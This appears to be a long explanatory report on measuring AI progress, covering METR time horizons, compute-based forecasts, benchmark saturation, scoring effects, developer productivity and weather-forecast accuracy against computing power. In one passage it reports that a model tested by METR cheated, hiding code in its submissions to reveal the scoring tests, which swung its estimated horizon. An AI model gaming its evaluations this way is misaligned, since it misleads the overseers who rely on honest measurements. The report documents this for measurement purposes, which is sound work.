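METR reported in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. The original trend, doubling every seven months, would have given only 2.4-fold growth. Kwa and colleagues had noted that progress might have accelerated since 2024, and the trend since 2024 did predict those nine months better. That is one comparison over less than a year, so it doesn't settle which period to fit the trend to now. Their prediction that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month can't be checked until 2030.

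Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings of the time horizon are larger steps than others, though a constant doubling time suggests that they are all equal. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems, letting a task's difficulty follow a flexible curve in the time it takes humans, whereas METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. The flexible version predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better on all 12 of their measures, though not always by a clear margin. In their fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

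This affects METR's trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each system's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's original horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where it is a poor guide to how long a task a system can complete. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily with length for tasks longer than the current ones.

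### Adding compute to the formula

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a formula to estimate what would happen to time horizons if compute growth slowed, though it requires strong assumptions. They begin with two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A·C is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the algorithms improve.

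Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate that keeps this fraction constant, which is λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate. The result is

growth of time horizon = γ·(1 + λ/β)·growth of compute

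where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of experiments that lead to better algorithms. Because horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that γ was constant as well. This makes F a power law.

They estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Together these give a multiplier of 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles about every 7 months. If compute only doubles every year, which halves its growth rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubles about every 13.5 months.

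A test of the power law compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, but the Llama models were run on METR's own tasks, in a less careful test than usual. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between model size and data. The horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

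This is reasonable evidence that more training compute lengthens the horizon when the method stays fixed. But it doesn't test the assumption that progress in algorithms depends on experimental compute, and that assumption accounts for almost half of the multiplier.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, reported by *The Information*, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, they forecast that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend predicts. For 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings in task length happen after the slowdown. For example, if the doubling time rose from 7 to 14 months, each remaining doubling would add seven months to the delay.

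They also relaxed two assumptions. When they added human researchers to the equation for algorithms, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. When they let γ decline at larger scales, as the levelling-off suggests it might, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success rose from two years to seven. The forecast is therefore much more sensitive to the shape of the curve than to the role of researchers.

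The dates already look too late. They start from the seven-month trend, and horizons have grown faster than that. From a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, even a doubling time of 196 days gives a one-month horizon in early 2028, before most of the projected slowdown. The formula could still be right about how a slowdown would affect later milestones. But if horizons have grown twice as fast since 2024 as before, then under the formula either compute must also have grown twice as fast, or γ or λ/β must have changed.

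### A calendar trend or a compute trend?

Compute grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, so a trend in time can't be told apart from a trend in compute until compute growth changes. If that growth halved, task length would still grow 3.3-fold over the next year if it followed the calendar with a seven-month doubling time, but only 1.8-fold if its growth rate fell in proportion to that of compute. The two predictions would differ by a factor of 1.8 after one year and 3.3 after two. METR's interval for a single system often extends a factor of two in each direction, so one year of slower growth might not be enough to tell them apart. Testing all the systems on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat easier, because they share some of the error.

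Comparing companies could answer the question sooner. If horizon follows compute, a developer whose compute grows much faster than another's should also see its horizon grow faster. This comparison requires figures for both compute and horizon, which were public for only seven systems in Costa's audit.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR report, published on 5 November, that draws on internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

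If METR is right, neither the date nor compute is a sufficient input. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded this possibility by assuming that compute, rather than human or AI labour, limits progress in algorithms. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the public report. The outcome measure was also a benchmark index instead of a time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

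### The measurement ceiling

The trend has become harder to extend because the tasks are almost too easy for the best systems. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. In the January version, 31 tasks took at least eight hours, and METR had human completion times for only five of them. Locating the 50% point well requires tasks on both sides of it, including many that the system fails. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described that model as the last system on the chart.

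Estimates were already fragile at 12 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few tasks on optimising machine-learning programs. Separately, when METR counted all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Better results lowered the estimate because they made the fitted curve steeper, and with no very long tasks in the set, the point where the curve crossed 50% depended largely on its steepness.

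Errors in the human times add to the problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which raises the estimated horizons of the strongest systems. A rough correction would reduce the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%.

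Cheating can affect the estimate even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use for scoring. The model's time horizon was estimated at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the fastest rate in the January table and about two and a half years at the slowest.

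Some forecasters now estimate horizons from other benchmarks. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the rule comes from systems that METR had already measured.

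Estimates made this way also seem far too high for everyday research work. Naam used records that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes for Google. The index-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam notes that experts may do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would explain much of the gap but leave a factor of three or four. The rest could come from vaguer instructions and messier work.

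METR has been trying other kinds of tests. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five difficult tasks to test the model's capabilities, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon" based on the same contest, which is the budget at which people and an AI system would achieve equal improvements. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models that METR tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Because the expenditure horizon is based on the size of an improvement, it remains useful when a system passes every task. So far it covers only one task, and the estimate of human costs relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort.

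*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's fourth-quarter update, again described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

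## Why progress is faster on some metrics than on others

AI models have improved at different speeds on different tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. By early September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%. The best score on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, took about twenty months to rise from 13.4% to 61.4%.

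Progress is faster on some metrics than on others partly because of how tests turn ability into a score, and probably also because of what developers train their models to do. Outside the laboratory, progress also depends on work that AI doesn't do. Researchers have tested a few of these causes by experiment, while others are plausible but untested.

### Time horizons in different fields

Percentages on different tests are hard to compare because each test has its own level of difficulty, but time horizons share a common unit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates them from existing benchmarks in several fields:

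| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Time horizons were much shorter in computer use than in programming, but they grew at about the same rate. The fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. One possible reason for it was clumsy mouse control. The paper that introduced OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. This explanation is less convincing for WebArena, where systems had short horizons even though they could read a web page's underlying code. OpenAI's own results suggest that progress has continued. *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6%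 on the newer OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These estimates are rough because many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, so METR had to assume that success falls with task length as it does on METR's own tasks. The choice of fields may also make progress look faster than it is, since people tend to build benchmarks where they expect AI to improve soon. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the US, are mostly missing from the benchmarks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

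The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a separate series of time horizons for cybersecurity, measured at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI calculated 4.2 months for METR's software tasks at the same success rate, so the two fields appear to be advancing at about the same speed. But in November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months for cybersecurity. That revision is much larger than the gap between the two fields, so a small difference in doubling times may mean very little.

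Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than AISI's trend predicted. They solved nearly all of the six longest tasks, so AISI couldn't tell how far their horizons extended or whether the trend had sped up.

Comparisons with human experts can be misleading too, because the experts' scores differ between fields. AISI reports that models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, with their performance in chemistry catching up. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so models had to score ten percentage points higher in chemistry than in biology to overtake them.

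### Percentages move fastest in the middle

A score that runs from 0 to 100% changes slowly when nearly all the tasks are too hard or too easy. The S-shaped curve behind combined benchmark scores shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a model's capability rises by 15 points a year. Two invented benchmarks are equally difficult, but one has a steepness of 0.3 and the other 0.1:

| Years before or after the score reaches 50% | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
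|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness 0.3 | 0.01% | 1% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| Steepness 0.1 | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% |

Going from 10% to 90% means raising the log-odds by 4.39. On the steep benchmark this takes 4.39/0.3, or 14.6 points of capability, which is about one year of progress. On the other it takes 43.9 points, or about three years at the same rate of capability growth.

ARC-AGI-3 shows the same effect in real scores. The launch figure of 0.5% comes from an April revision, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had given 0.37% in March. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives the next two scores, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the one for Claude Opus 5:

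| Model | Score | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | 0.5% | −5.3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The first step is 1 percentage point and the last is more than 32, but in log-odds the steps are much closer in size, and the last is not the largest.

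However, this effect can't explain the contrast with Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 5.8 units of log-odds in under six months, while scores on the exam rose by 2.3 in twenty months. Even on this scale, progress on ARC-AGI-3 was eight or nine times as fast as on the exam.

Part of the remaining gap may come from ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule. According to The Decoder, the score for a completed level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. A system that takes three times as many actions as the person gets 11%, one that takes twice as many gets 25%, and one that takes the same number gets 100%, so modest gains in efficiency can raise the score a lot. Because the score isn't a simple share of tasks completed, log-odds are only an approximate scale for it.

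The games may also depend on a common skill, which is inferring the rules. If they do, a model that gets better at this will improve on many games at once, which makes the curve steep. Once the best models had worked out the rules, they usually played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions even in games they could solve. The common skill is a plausible interpretation of how the models played, but it isn't a measurement of the steepness.

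### Long tasks multiply small errors

If a task has n steps and each one succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes a difference that is hard to notice in a ten-step task, but it more than doubles the success rate in a hundred-step task.

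METR's comparison of fields supports this explanation, because length mattered mainly where it added steps. Programming problems that took people longer were also harder for AI. Answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps, and length made less difference in video tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

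The formula is too simple, though. It implies that a system's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32). In METR's data, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average, which makes the 80% horizon only about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Tasks of the same length probably differ in difficulty, and systems can sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes.

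Requiring several successes in a row has a similar effect on scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions, many about pictures, in groups of four closely related prompts. The best five models got 96–98% right on single attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across related prompts and repeated attempts, their average fell to 85.8%. Four independent attempts at 96–98% would all succeed 85–92% of the time, so compounding errors account for most of the drop. Because the models and questions stayed the same, this is direct evidence for the effect of scoring.

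Strict marking can make progress on office work look slow for the same reason. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark in which models carry out projects using thousands of emails, messages and data files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. If a task had 20 independent criteria, a model that met each one 84% of the time would meet all of them on 3% of tasks. A model that met each one 95% of the time would meet all of them on 36%.

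### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The same multiplication is central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. For example, GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2×10²² operations, and then they improved sharply.

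Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. An exact-match score gives no credit unless every token of the answer is right. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model's accuracy on each one improves steadily:

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
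| Whole answer correct | 3% | 17% | 59% | 95% |

Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens were wrong, and the improvement became smooth. Using more test questions also helped, because a small test can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two metrics: exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the model's top choice is correct. Schaeffer's team also produced sudden jumps in the measured performance of image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

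These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump, but the smoother metric isn't necessarily more useful, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation for jumps. They found that prediction error often improved before accuracy did, but noted that this didn't tell them when accuracy would start to rise.

Later work suggests that the choice of metric doesn't fully explain sudden jumps in performance. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes and compared them by their prediction error instead of their compute. On some tests, including arithmetic word problems and general knowledge, the models did no better than chance until their error fell below a certain level. The threshold remained when the researchers used continuous metrics. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training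 small models directly on a task made the jump appear at a smaller scale, and used this to predict jumps in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

### Answers that a machine can check

Developers can train a model by letting it attempt a problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. This is much cheaper when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and many programming tasks. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as one reason for AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2021, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a school-level test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By late 2026, OpenAI's models were working on research problems.

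Most benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models to do better on them. METR therefore expects benchmarks to be easier than the real work they represent, but it doesn't know whether AI also improves on them faster. Developers can target a test's format without seeing its questions. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, quadrupled the record on that test.

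The Decoder compares this result with scores on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, level with two other leading models, but its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with familiar mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles. Alternatively, the two tests may measure different things. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain on ARC-AGI-3.

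Differences between companies also suggest that training priorities matter. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The two scores correlated at 0.72. Google's models scored 5.5 points higher in science than the overall trend predicted from their programming scores, while Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. Amin relied mostly on scores the companies published themselves, and these can't show which training choices caused the difference.

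Progress isn't always slower on tasks that can't be checked automatically. For the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether AI has completed freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs, to a standard that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8% of projects. This took eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Measured in log-odds per month, progress was about twice as fast as on Humanity's Last Exam, where the answers are much easier to check. Some of the gain came from better software for running the models, including a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work.

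Automatic checking is therefore a plausible cause of faster progress, but the size of its effect is unknown. Unlike any of these comparisons, a good experiment would train copies of one model with equal amounts of compute and data, some on tasks with automatic checks and others on tasks that people have to judge.

### Data, inference compute and software

The supply of training data is another plausible cause. Developers have huge amounts of text and code, but far fewer recordings of people operating office software or handling objects. That fits the pattern of progress, but the comparisons between fields aren't a convincing test because they don't change the amount of data in one field while keeping the training method and compute fixed.

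The evidence is better for inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old and new systems. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. In simulated attacks on company networks, performance was still likely to improve beyond 100 million tokens, and newer models benefited the most. Progress can therefore be faster in fields where extra computation helps, because developers use more of it on each task and newer models make better use of it.

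Extra computation improves some metrics more than others. Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception caused 73% of the remaining wrong answers on their elementary questions, and that additional reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. If a model has misread a picture, it can't reason its way to the right count of the objects in it. Amin found a similar difference between science and programming. When GPT-5.4 used more inference compute, its science score rose by 7.8 points relative to what its programming score predicted, though this result covers only one model.

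The harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test, can matter even more. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the standard one, the model could keep only the notes it chose to write. With the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
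| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the other harness, effort made almost no difference because every score was near the ceiling. These are controlled comparisons of a single model, so they show that inference compute and software can change its score by tens of percentage points.

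Such settings also make the benchmark's history harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with two similar settings, compared with its official score of 7.8%. That would put it ahead of Claude Opus 5, which later held the official record with 30.2%. The exact gain is uncertain because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold improvement, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8. The two figures may come from different sets of games.

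General settings like these differ from software written for a particular puzzle. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

### Faulty and leaked questions

Mistakes in a test's answer key can make progress look slower near the top of the scale. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 85%. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its older tests and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

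Such mistakes don't explain why scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so much faster. If 15% of the exam's questions were impossible to get right, the corrected scores would rise from about 16% to 72% instead of from 13.4% to 61.4%, a gain of 2.6 units of log-odds instead of 2.3. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 would still be about eight times as fast as on the exam.

Benchmark faults may also be one reason strong models' scores bunch together. In Amin's data, the top five programming models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, at around 80%, but 9.1 points apart in science. A few very hard tasks could produce the same plateau, so the scores alone don't show the cause.

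Leaked questions have the opposite effect, because a model may have memorised the answers during training. Researchers usually check for this by comparing scores on public questions with scores on new private ones. However, a gap between the scores can also come from a difference in difficulty, as the comparison between ARC-AGI-3 and Witness shows.

### From writing code to releasing software

Better performance on a task doesn't produce an equal gain in finished work if people still have to do other parts of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They estimated how activity changed after developers adopted three generations of AI tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

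| Measure | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

A researcher who measured commits would therefore find a gain of 180%, while one who measured releases would find 30%, even with the same developers using the same tools.

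To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues used a production function in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that AI output is a poor replacement for the human effort that follows it. As an example with invented equal weights, one stage could follow the formula

Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

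Here Y is the stage's output, X is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If X and H both start at 1, doubling X raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of X raises it by only 26%. Code review can delay releases in this way even if writing the code takes almost no effort.

The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and developers may start using AI just as they begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and the researchers ran the same analysis on programming tools without AI as a check. They cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, so the effects also depend on who uses the tools and for what.

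Their estimates are also limited because they couldn't measure software quality directly and their data largely exclude software that companies make for internal use. The ratio between commits and releases could also change as AI does more of the reviewing, which would ease the bottleneck.

Work benchmarks leave out some of these later stages. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of these benchmarks and concluded that their tasks were too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could fully automate a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

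Demand can limit progress even after the software is finished. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four online marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet, but the data can't show which.

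## Weather forecasting and oil exploration: accuracy against simulation power

Weather forecasts are easier to score than most AI systems because forecasters can compare each prediction with the weather that followed. The records go back decades, and weather agencies kept buying larger computers throughout. In the study by Thompson and colleagues that covered chess and Go, the accuracy of three-day weather forecasts tracked computing power more closely than any other outcome measure did. Models that learn from past weather have since produced more accurate forecasts with far less computing, so the relationship between accuracy and computing power can change with the forecasting method.

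### How a forecast uses computing power

Numerical weather prediction calculates future weather from the laws of physics. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and starts from an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in every cell. It then uses equations for the movement of air and heat to calculate conditions a few minutes later, and repeats this step until it reaches the end of the forecast. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes the main model then in use at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It had two million columns of cells and advanced ten minutes per step, so a ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps.

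A finer grid captures smaller weather systems and mountains but needs much more computation. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells, and about eight times as much work. It usually also requires halving the time step, which raises the work to about sixteen times. ECMWF reduced its horizontal spacing from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, a factor of 23. If the vertical spacing had shrunk by the same factor, the grid would have had about 12,700 times as many cells.

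Computing power also goes into the physics within each cell. Thunderstorms and turbulence are often too small for the grid, so the model estimates their average effect with approximate formulas, and more detailed formulas take longer to run. Forecasters then repeat the whole calculation from slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in those conditions can grow into large ones. In 2015, ECMWF ran an ensemble of 50 extra forecasts this way to see how far the outcomes spread.

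Before running a forecast, the computer has to estimate the current weather. Data assimilation does this by adjusting the starting conditions until a short model run matches recent observations. This took ECMWF around 100 passes through the model. Both the assimilation and the forecast have to finish in time to be useful, so an agency that wants a finer grid needs a faster computer.

### The record at NOAA

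Thompson and colleagues used forecasts from the US weather agency NOAA. Their outcome measure was the average error in predicted maximum and minimum temperatures, in degrees Fahrenheit, and their input was the capacity of NOAA's computers. They fitted a semi-log relation for each forecast length, and then repeated the analysis with changes from one observation to the next:

| Days ahead | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
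|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in error per tenfold increase in computing power (°F) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| R² | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Observations | 22 | 22 | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Fall in error, estimated from changes (°F) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year over those 45 years, or 8.1 tenfold increases in total. At the fitted rate of 0.33°F per tenfold increase, the error should have fallen by 2.7°F, close to the actual fall of 2.8°F. This agreement isn't an independent check, because the rate was fitted to the same record.

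Reducing the error by another 1°F would require about 1,000 times as much computing power, which would take 17 years to reach at the historical growth rate.

That estimate depends on the shape of the curve. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the three-day error by about 8%. It fits almost as well, with an R² of 0.92, but it implies that cutting the error from 3.0°F to 2.0°F would take about 90,000 times as much computing power. The figure of 1,000 is probably too optimistic, because the semi-log line would reach zero error after nine more tenfold increases. Even the power law has no minimum error, although the chaotic behaviour of the atmosphere suggests that there is one.

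The date accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's computing power, so a formula with only the date would probably fit almost as well. Estimates based on changes avoid this shared trend and show a much weaker effect. The effect is still clear for three-day forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.35°F. For four- and five-day forecasts, the estimates are close to zero, and their intervals exclude the original slopes. Forecasters, like chess programmers, may need time to exploit new hardware, but the longer forecasts give little support for a slope of a third of a degree.

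### Satellites, observations and physics

Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts of large-scale weather patterns three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Computing power in weather forecasting grew about tenfold every five years, so each extra day of skill coincided with a hundredfold increase. Fits to NOAA's record imply a similar rate of improvement, since forecasting one day further ahead adds about 0.5°F of error and a decade of growth in computing power removes about 0.6°F.

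Several other things improved over the same period, and the clearest evidence comes from comparing the two hemispheres. In the early 1980s, ECMWF's forecasts were much worse for the southern hemisphere than for the northern, but the gap had nearly closed soon after 1999. One global model on one computer produces the forecasts for both hemispheres, so a faster machine alone doesn't readily explain why the south caught up. Bauer and colleagues attribute the improvement to better use of satellite data through a new method of data assimilation, which ECMWF introduced in 1997 after researchers in the field had spent more than ten years developing it. The method lets the computer fit observations made at different times over several hours, including satellite measurements that don't correspond directly to temperature or wind.

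Better knowledge of the starting conditions can make a forecast much more accurate even when the model stays the same. Bauer and colleagues describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014. Researchers traced much of the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast while steering that one region towards what had actually happened, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. Forecasters couldn't have done this at the time because they didn't have the later data, but the result shows how much they might have gained from better observations.

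Better physics also improves forecasts, both directly and by making the model agree more closely with observations, which lets data assimilation use more of them. Bauer and colleagues therefore consider it difficult to separate the contributions of the model, the assimilation method and the observations. All three depend on computing power, because assimilating satellite data and running more detailed physics both require more of it. As in chess, the slope of 0.33°F probably includes some of the benefit of these other improvements, so a faster computer alone would improve forecasts by less.

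A recent upgrade also combined more computing power with other changes. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that a new version of ECMWF's physics-based model, introduced in November 2024, brought the largest single improvement in its ensemble forecasts of the upper air since 2011. The upgrade added temperature readings from near the ground to the data assimilation and changed how the ensemble represents uncertainty in the physics. It also increased the resolution of one part of the assimilation system, which takes more computing power.

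### Forecasts learned from past weather

Developers build a machine-learned weather model by training a neural network on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. The model doesn't solve the equations of physics. To forecast ten days ahead, it runs 40 times, with each prediction serving as the starting point for the next.

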